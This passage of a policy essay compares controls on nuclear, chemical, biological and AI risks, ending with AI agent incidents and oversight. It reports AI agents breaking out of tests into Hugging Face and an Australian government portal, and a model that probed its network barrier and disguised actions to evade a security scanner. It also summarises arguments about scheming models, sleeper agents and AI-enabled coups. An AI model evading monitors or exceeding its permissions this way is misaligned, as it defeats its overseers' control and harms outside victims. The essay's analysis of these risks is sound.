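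Ding's explanation persuasively accounts for why a sentence was enough in 1962 and years of joint work were necessary in the 1990s. It is harder to show that lack of trust between experts decided the Chinese case, because fear of spying could have blocked the help anyway. Trust between scientists also doesn't guarantee that cooperation will last. Russia ended most of the joint security work in late 2014, after seizing Crimea, although many of the scientists had known each other for over twenty years. American and Chinese officials opened a nuclear security centre together near Beijing in 2016 but have since let their official contacts lapse, according to NTI (2026), a Washington organisation that held talks between experts from the two countries there in July.

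There is also a case against helping a rival at all. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may keep more of them ready to fire, and anyone who learns how a lock works may learn how to defeat it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes the same danger in AI, where methods that make a Chinese system safer might also make it more capable. It suggests that the United States avoid giving technical help and instead talk with China about risk management and incident reporting.

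### Two AI intrusions in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke out of an OpenAI test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, and published its technical report on 26 August.

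The other case was slower. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The portal was connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agents got in during June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. Without the exact days in June and August, the delays can only be ranges:

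| Interval | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to OpenAI's knowledge | 32 days | 91 days |
| OpenAI's knowledge to telling Australia | 10 days | 40 days |
| Intrusion to telling Australia | 72 days | 101 days |

Only better monitoring can shorten the time a developer takes to notice what its agents have done. A firm rule can shorten the time it then takes to report it, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write reporting deadlines into law. OpenAI's report to Australia would have barely met a ten-day deadline, like the one for American pilots, and only if the company had learned of the intrusion on the last day of August.

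OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a detailed report on the Hugging Face intrusion. Babcock & Wilcox told its customers much less before Three Mile Island. But OpenAI was investigating itself and deciding what to tell whom, and a developer that expects blame or lost customers has good reason to delay. A neutral body like the one NASA runs could at least take the first report.

Copying the aviation system would be difficult, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. Readers could often identify the company behind a report even with its name removed, especially if the report described the model. It would be easier to keep individual employees anonymous.

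INPO is a closer match in size, since there are only a few leading AI companies. They also have some reason to fear one another's accidents, because a disaster at one could lead to strict rules for all. But they compete for the same customers, which most electricity companies didn't in 1979. Competitors may also learn what an agent can do from an honest account of how it escaped. And AI companies don't yet have a shared insurer that charges more for a poor grade, or a regulator like the one that closed Peach Bottom.

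### The proposed incident registry

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can hack and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The scientists want developers to start by cutting these models off from outside networks, and they think voluntary commitments by the companies are not enough.

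In Ding's terms, cutting a test system off from the internet is an easy lesson to share, because developers can apply it without learning anything about a competitor's model. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, thinks this precaution could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. Developers would have to cooperate much more closely to learn how to supervise thousands of agents that need the internet for their work.

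Walsh compares the proposed body to independent investigations of air accidents. Unlike NASA's reporting system, these investigations cover known events, name the airline and publish their findings. Such investigations suit an intrusion with an outside victim, who has a right to know what happened. NASA's approach suits near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave a test and fails, which nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about. The scientists say the registry should eventually be public. Some delay makes sense, since an early report could show attackers an unrepaired weakness, but "eventually" could also become an excuse to publish nothing for years.

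Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. Even if he's right, a registry would be useful, because reporting systems in aviation and nuclear power deal mostly with engineering and human failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said that the EU's existing AI law could deal with rogue systems, which is a better argument against a new body, at least within Europe.

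### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and, in the Chinese foreign ministry's words, to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said a meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

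The channel has a narrower purpose than INPO or a registry. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and the channel would let American officials explain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He also expected the countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that his remarks didn't make clear whether the channel was working yet.

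Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). These accounts don't say whether anyone had set up the incident channel.

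Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end of the line. A stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash might all qualify. Older agreements between adversaries answered more of these questions. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, which already had a hotline, promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk starting a nuclear war. In 1986 Swedish radiation detectors raised the alarm about Chernobyl before Moscow did. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which sets out when a state must report and what it must include, such as the time, place and likely cause.

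The American and Chinese governments would also have to believe what they told each other. A government that had ordered an attack would call to say it was an accident, just as an innocent one would. Computer records might help show which was true, but sharing them could reveal what the agents can do and how the victim's defences failed. The government making the call would also need to know that something had happened. Washington couldn't have warned Australia about the Medicare intrusion in June or July, because OpenAI didn't know about it yet.

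## What stops a small private group?

A private group has usually signed no treaty and declared no sites to inspectors. If it fails, either the work was too hard or someone who dealt with the group, such as a supplier, neighbour or colleague, noticed and acted.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect that began as a yoga school in the 1980s and had about 10,000 followers in Japan by the mid-1990s. It had assets that some estimates put as high as $1 billion, a compound near Mount Fuji, and several members with scientific degrees. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end, and from 1990 his followers tried to make weapons. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation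 to Terrorists*.

The most useful account of the weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011). According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, they interviewed senior members, some on death row, and relied especially on Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who had helped make the sarin. Prisoners have reasons to play down their own guilt, but these had less reason to lie about why a fermenter didn't work.

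The biological programme failed. The sect tried to make botulinum toxin and then anthrax, and sprayed what it produced around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993 it pumped anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building, and neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists later found that the bacteria belonged to a strain used in animal vaccines, which is practically harmless to people.

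The sect had more success with sarin, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, in June 1994. But the plant it built to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly, and for the Tokyo attack it made an impure batch in a hurry and spread it by a crude method. A purer batch would probably have killed many more people.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the difference to unwritten know-how. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The sect's chief biologist had studied viruses, which is poor preparation for growing bacteria in bulk, while its chief chemist was working much closer to his own field.

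The comparison is fairly good because both programmes had the same leader and funds, though it covers only one sect. The need for tacit skill may also protect less than it once did. In a 2025 trial, novices attempted laboratory work with help from AI models. An analysis of their transcripts found that the models often gave wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may well stop giving bad advice without making up for the lack of hands-on skill.

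Difficulties delayed the sect, but Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade it. The delay left about five years in which somebody could have intervened, and the police had several chances. In November 1989, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for families of recruits, along with his wife and baby son. Police found a sect badge in the family's flat but didn't follow it up properly. In July 1994, people living near the compound complained of fumes, and that autumn police found traces of sarin by-products in the soil there. A newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police raided the compound on 22 March, two days after the Tokyo attack.

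Japanese police waited partly because Aum had legal status as a religious body, and they were wary of repeating the religious persecution of the years before 1945. Each prefecture also had its own force, which knew about its own part of the case. After the Matsumoto attack, detectives spent months on the wrong suspect, a local man whose wife had been gravely injured by the gas. Japan also had no specific law yet against making sarin.

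Danzig and his co-authors found that the police were remarkably slow to act, but that even the threat of a raid disrupted the sect's work. After the newspaper report, the sect destroyed most of its sarin and hid the equipment, so it had to make the sarin for the Tokyo attack in a hurry. Ordinary policing a few months earlier might have prevented the attack. Acting late also did harm, because the sect had heard that a raid was coming and apparently hoped the attack would distract the police.

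### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a firm that supplied Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers back to Pakistan, and used them to build an enrichment plant for the country's bomb. From the late 1980s he and a circle of businessmen sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

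Libya's order shows how the business worked. A Malaysian factory made precision parts, which its owners said they thought were for the oil and gas industry. Traders in Dubai handled shipping and paperwork, and Swiss, German and South African engineers supplied other equipment. A customs officer in any of these countries would have seen, at most, some crates of machined metal. Iraq's purchases before 1991 stayed hidden for the same reason, but Khan's suppliers had organised themselves to exploit this weakness.

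Frits Veerman, a Dutch colleague of Khan's, told his superiors in the 1970s that he suspected Khan of spying. Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister, said decades later that the Dutch had held back from arresting Khan in 1975 because the CIA wanted to watch him.

American and British intelligence eventually got inside the network, helped by one of its Swiss engineers. In October 2003 they had a German ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already negotiating with London and Washington, and in December it gave up its weapons programmes. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan's government said he had acted without its approval. Many outsiders doubt this because some of the deals would have been hard to carry out without the army's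 help. The network may therefore have been less private than it looked.

Years of watching helped the intelligence agencies map Khan's network, but his customers kept receiving equipment while the agencies watched. Libya spent tens of millions of dollars on parts but didn't have enough people who knew how to make them work. By 2003 it hadn't enriched any uranium, and much of what it had bought was still in boxes. Iran, with more engineers and more time, did learn to run the machines.

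The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which required every state to pass and enforce laws forbidding private groups to make, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to help or finance anyone who tried. States also had to secure dangerous materials and control their borders, exports, goods passing through their ports, and the brokering and financing of sales. If these rules had been in force in Malaysia and Dubai, Khan's suppliers would have needed export licences and risked prosecution for lying about the buyer.

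The resolution binds all UN members, including those that never joined the weapons treaties, but checks on compliance are weak. The Council asked for "appropriate effective" laws without defining them, and a committee reads the reports states submit about themselves. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export-control law only in 2010.

### He Jiankui

In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, edited the genes of human embryos and had doctors implant them. He needed far less than Aum or Khan: cheap gene-editing materials used by laboratories around the world, a few colleagues, a cooperative fertility clinic and willing couples. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus commonly uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born that autumn, and a third child in 2019. The danger was to the children and any descendants,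 who might inherit unintended changes.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade this, but they carried no criminal penalty. A Shenzhen court later found that the team had forged an ethics approval. The team had also sent other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules barred men with HIV from this kind of fertility treatment. The clinic's checks depended on documents and samples that the team supplied.

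Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's work on gene-edited babies before it became public. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University told He the plan was reckless, heard no more and assumed He had dropped it. Porteus later said he could have raised the alarm. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello disapproved and asked not to be kept informed, but stayed on as an adviser. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor, urged him to get ethics approval, and a Stanford inquiry cleared Quake of wrongdoing. None of them told the public or the Chinese authorities. They had no obvious office to report to, and professional norms discouraged them from disclosing a colleague's unpublished work.

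The norm against editing babies therefore led people to object in private but was too weak to make them act. The experiment became public in November 2018 largely because He Jiankui wanted it to. He had added it to a public trial registry and prepared a publicity campaign. The journalist Antonio Regalado found the registry entry days before He was due to speak at a conference in Hong Kong. A scientist who didn't want credit could have kept the experiment secret for much longer.

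In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. From March 2021, China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison. In 2023 it tightened ethics reviews, but the sociologist Joy Zhang warned that the new rules still dealt poorly with research outside conventional institutions. This weakness matters because, according to Chinese investigators, He had raised the money for his work himself.

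### Asilomar and the power of the funder

American biologists had faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed that riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them.

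In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines. Universities set up local biosafety committees to review experiments, and an institution that broke the rules could lose its grants. Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

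Companies that took no NIH money could ignore its guidelines without losing a grant. Many followed them voluntarily, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for everyone within its limits. Congress considered several bills that year but passed none. The system would have had little power over He Jiankui if he had been privately funded, and none over Aum.

Recombinant DNA research has caused no known epidemic. The Asilomar conference often gets the credit, but the experiments also turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, and the NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists who want to be careful can agree on how to do it, but it is almost no evidence about people who don't want to be careful.

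### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories now routinely order DNA online. A customer sends the sequence as text, and a company makes the molecule and ships it. Few laboratories can do without these suppliers, so made-to-order DNA may be a chokepoint, an input that is hard to replace and comes from few sources. Advanced chips may be one for AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that a customer bought a fragment of smallpox DNA without proper vetting in 2006. Leading companies began screening orders later that decade.

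Screening starts with software that compares the DNA order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for, then fill or refuse the order. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a division of labour in which companies spot suspicious orders and governments investigate the people behind them.

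For most of this time, screening has been voluntary. Jason Gammack, a DNA company executive, calls it "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, and says a firm that skips screening may win orders that a careful one turns down. By 2024 the big suppliers commonly screened orders, but Mehta and Hopkins found that smaller ones did so inconsistently.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% screen and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random would then succeed 28% of the time, and one who can try another supplier after each refusal would have an 81% chance of succeeding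 within five attempts. If every refusal promptly reaches the police, the buyer may be stopped after the first one. Reporting refused orders could therefore matter as much as signing up more suppliers. The 28% figure also assumes that the buyer doesn't know which suppliers are lax, which Monrad and colleagues want to keep secret.

Software that screens for known dangers may miss redesigned ones. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues used AI models to suggest altered versions of hazardous proteins, then ran the sequences through several screening programs. For every protein, some versions got past at least one program. An update then caught 97% of the altered versions, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

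The team worked only on computers and never made the proteins, so it didn't show that the altered versions would be harmful. Developers also had their update ready before the study appeared, a good example of first warning the people who can fix a flaw. But the 97% figure applies to the designs in that test, and new AI models will produce different ones. Making the software more sensitive can also raise more false alarms. The same review describes another study, in which a standard search tool wrongly linked an average of 34% of results to dangerous sequences. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to approve orders without checking them properly.

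### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that partly enforces DNA screening in the United States. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, and flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

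The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It works through the funder, as the NIH guidelines did fifty years ago, and has much the same gap. Sources outside the federal government fund an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

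Outside the United States, rules are patchier still, and some countries have no explicit screening framework, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*:

| Place | Position |
|---|---|
| European Union | A proposed law would make all sellers and manufacturers screen, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
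| New Zealand | A bill would require screening, but it has stalled over other provisions on genetic modification |
| China | No national screening rules, though some major suppliers follow the industry's own |

Mehta and Hopkins argue that America can do a lot alone. It buys 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow its rules, which might then affect about half of all orders. But the rules would have to cover the whole American market. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write such rules. Neither it nor a similar House bill has passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early.

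Other experts praised the November policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought it would make misuse harder, but worried that very short pieces of DNA fall below the limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly.

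### When the inputs become common

A chokepoint works only while the input stays scarce. Monrad and colleagues write that screening gene-length orders is already inadequate by itself, because newer methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. They are extending their work to contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens, and they admit they might one day give screening a lower priority.

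Suppose, for illustration, that each group able to build something dangerous has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in any year. If there are 100 such groups, the chance that at least one tries is about 1% a year, and a regulator that licenses all 100 can watch every one. If cheaper inputs raise the number of groups to 10,000, the chance rises to about 63% a year, and equally strict licences for the 100 largest cover only 1% of the groups.

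The calculation exaggerates the danger in one way, because a group that can buy the materials may not be able to use them. Aum and Libya both had money and equipment and still struggled. Large organisations also usually acquire new abilities first, so licensing them can delay the danger. But skills spread too, and He Jiankui's were common enough in 2018 that many laboratories could have done what he did.

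When thousands of groups are capable, the authorities depend much more on people who happen to notice something odd. In the United States, unlicensed biological laboratories have operated until somebody discovered them by accident, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Aum's neighbours did complain, and Porteus did object. In both cases, a known place to report such worries, with someone obliged to follow them up, would have cost little. It still wouldn't catch everybody, which is why Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which help no matter who starts an outbreak.

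## What if the closed group is inside a government or a leading company?

Aum Shinrikyo had to hide from the police, but a closed group inside a government has their support. It also has public money and can choose from among the country's scientists, and it may not be breaking any rule that an outsider could report. The Manhattan Project is still the best-documented example.

### Who knew about the bomb

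General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, made compartmentalisation a firm rule, both to stop spies and to keep scientists focused on their own work. At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, and most of them didn't know they were helping to make a bomb.

Most elected politicians knew no more than the workers. The War Department hid the project's cost, which reached about $2 billion, inside the army's budget. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, began asking about the plants, but he stopped when the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked him to. The next year Stimson and his colleagues briefed seven leaders of the 531-member Congress to keep the money coming. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

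By then Soviet intelligence had been following the project for years. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

Groves could have replied that his rule was weakest at Los Alamos. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists there talk to one another across divisions, because they couldn't design a bomb otherwise. But Fuchs worked on the calculations for the design he gave away, so even a strict rule would have let him see it. Compartmentalisation is much better at keeping information from a senator who asks questions than from a spy whose job requires it.

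### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The physicist Richard Feynman described a more immediate danger in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the bomb designers at Los Alamos, but the army kept the two sites largely ignorant of each other's work. When Emilio Segrè of Los Alamos was finally allowed to visit, he saw men wheeling around a big bottle of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the enriched material the same way, and they said they would.

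The officers at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and thought they were safe as long as they kept less than that together. Nobody had told them that water reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. It slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235 atoms. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal must weigh about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction, but in a tank of water less than 1 kg of uranium-235 can be enough. The tank wouldn't explode like a bomb, but the radiation could kill anyone nearby.

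Oppenheimer sent Feynman to investigate, and Feynman found the problem was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another stack on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through walls, so the two stacks had to be treated as one.

Feynman needed the army's permission to explain any of this. Oppenheimer had told him to say that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how the danger arose. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. Once the engineers understood neutrons, they could redesign the plant themselves.

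A list of instructions from Los Alamos would have been a poor substitute, because nobody there knew where Oak Ridge kept its boxes. The people who knew the physics and the people who knew the building had to talk to each other. The operators at Chernobyl were in a similar position. They had a rule about control rods but did not know the most important reason for it.

Feynman liked a good story and may have embellished this one over thirty years, but the danger was real. In 1999, workers at Tokaimura in Japan who had little training in this hazard poured too much enriched uranium solution into a tank, and two of them died.

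### AI models that improve their successors

An AI company can use a new model for months before outsiders see it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes how this could end badly. A company will want to use its best model to build a better one, since that is its most valuable problem. The better model then takes over more of the research. The company may also stop selling its best systems to keep competitors from benefiting.

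Suppose one of these models has acquired aims its developer didn't intend and conceals them, which researchers call scheming. Because it performs well, the company gives it more computing power and fewer restrictions. Whenever it gets around a rule unnoticed and gets good results by doing so, training reinforces that behavior. By the time staff discover the problem, they may be unable to stop the model because it has too much control over the company's computers and the training of its successors.

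Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with a simple sum. They assume that better algorithms normally cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, a threefold gain. If AI researchers raise this to a ninefold gain, the time *t* needed for a normal year's progress is given by

9^t = 3, so t = ½

and a year's progress takes six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it, because two successive threefold gains make a ninefold one. Three times the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year, and a normal year's progress would take four months. Both speeds are hypothetical anyway.

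Scheming is the weakest step in the argument. Stix and colleagues argue that some models will scheme because nobody has yet found a reliable way to prevent it. The evidence they had in 2025 came from controlled tests, and they describe the scheming in those tests as incompetent. A model that cheats clumsily is very different from one that hides a stable aim through repeated retraining. But the earlier steps don't depend on scheming. Even a perfectly obedient model could advance so quickly inside one company that governments would have no time to prepare.

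### Coups with a small staff

An obedient model could also be dangerous if it obeyed the wrong people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems could replace them, a leader would no longer need their consent.

The replacements might be openly loyal to one person, such as a president who insists that military robots obey him. They might also be secretly loyal. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could do the same to its successor, until compromised systems were running part of the army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A few people could also keep the most capable model for themselves and use it to plan a takeover or hack into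 other people's weapons.

The hardest step is going from controlling software to controlling armed force. Forethought says that all of this requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and that the schemes involving loyal robots also require armies to give AI control of their weapons. Armies will probably be careful about that, though Forethought fears that competition with a rival could rush them. Hidden loyalties may also be difficult to pass on. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular cue appears, but that doesn't show that a model could pass its loyalty on to the next one unnoticed.

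Exclusive access is the most plausible part of the argument, because companies already use models that nobody else has. The advantage may be small and brief at first. It would become much more dangerous if one company got far ahead.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

In his 2025 post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects the leading AGI project to keep its most capable systems secret from the public. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any mental work at least as well as the best humans.) A small group would then judge whether the systems were safe, without most of the experts who could spot its mistakes, and would gain enormous power without public consent.

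Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway, and thinks the Chinese government would find out about a secret American project, just as the Soviet government found out about the Manhattan Project.

This is the weakest part of Kokotajlo's argument, and the Soviet case partly counts against it. Stalin's spies had been reporting on the American bomb for years, but he gave the Soviet project top priority only after Hiroshima. A dramatic AI announcement might likewise persuade a government to spend much more, even if its spies already knew the facts. But his point about safety still holds, because a company can ask more experts to check its work without announcing every breakthrough.

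### What OpenAI saw inside its own company

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, described the company's internal use of a model that could work on one task for a very long time. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Outsiders therefore knew that the model existed and was good at mathematics, but not that it had also been breaking out of its restrictions.

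In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the barrier between it and the internet, found one, and posted the results publicly. Other participants copied the model's method before OpenAI could take the post down, and an Anthropic model later built on that method.

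In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. Each action might have looked harmless on its own, so controls that check one action at a time could miss the plan.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

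This is good evidence for the first half of Apollo's argument, because internal use was risky before any release and OpenAI's existing tests had missed the problems. It is weak evidence for scheming, because the model openly explained in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get past the scanner. The model was still pursuing the task people had given it, but by means they had forbidden.

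The episode also shows that a company can catch a problem and stop. But OpenAI chose what to look for, when to restart, and when to tell everyone else. It published its account several weeks after the restart, and on the same day it concluded that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face intrusion. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

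### Notice before internal use

When a company sells a model, customers and independent researchers soon find some of its faults. They can't do this for a model used only inside the company, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most legal duties still begin only when a company releases a model.

Stix and colleagues want companies to document a model's capabilities, testing and safeguards before their own staff start using it. Companies would show this document to selected employees and government agencies rather than publish all of it. They suggest governments could offer help with energy supplies and security in return.

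Such notice would probably have led somebody to ask OpenAI awkward questions earlier, but it wouldn't have revealed faults that OpenAI didn't know about. Somebody also has to check the company's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did this for part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a survey about how people used the model had too small a sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had given METR unpublished material for the review, so someone reading only the public report would have had less information.

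Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This access included the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer, with continuing access to its models and staff. OpenAI tried a short version of this from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood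 had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose independently whatever it removed.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators into AI companies and giving them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic first named Accenture as an evaluator, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had objected to this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

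Anthropic's next arrangement was better. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages and can speak only to certain staff. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. None of the four will focus on checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

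| Evaluator | Access | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | One researcher each, escorted, using OpenAI devices | A broad summary, without independent disclosure of what OpenAI removed |
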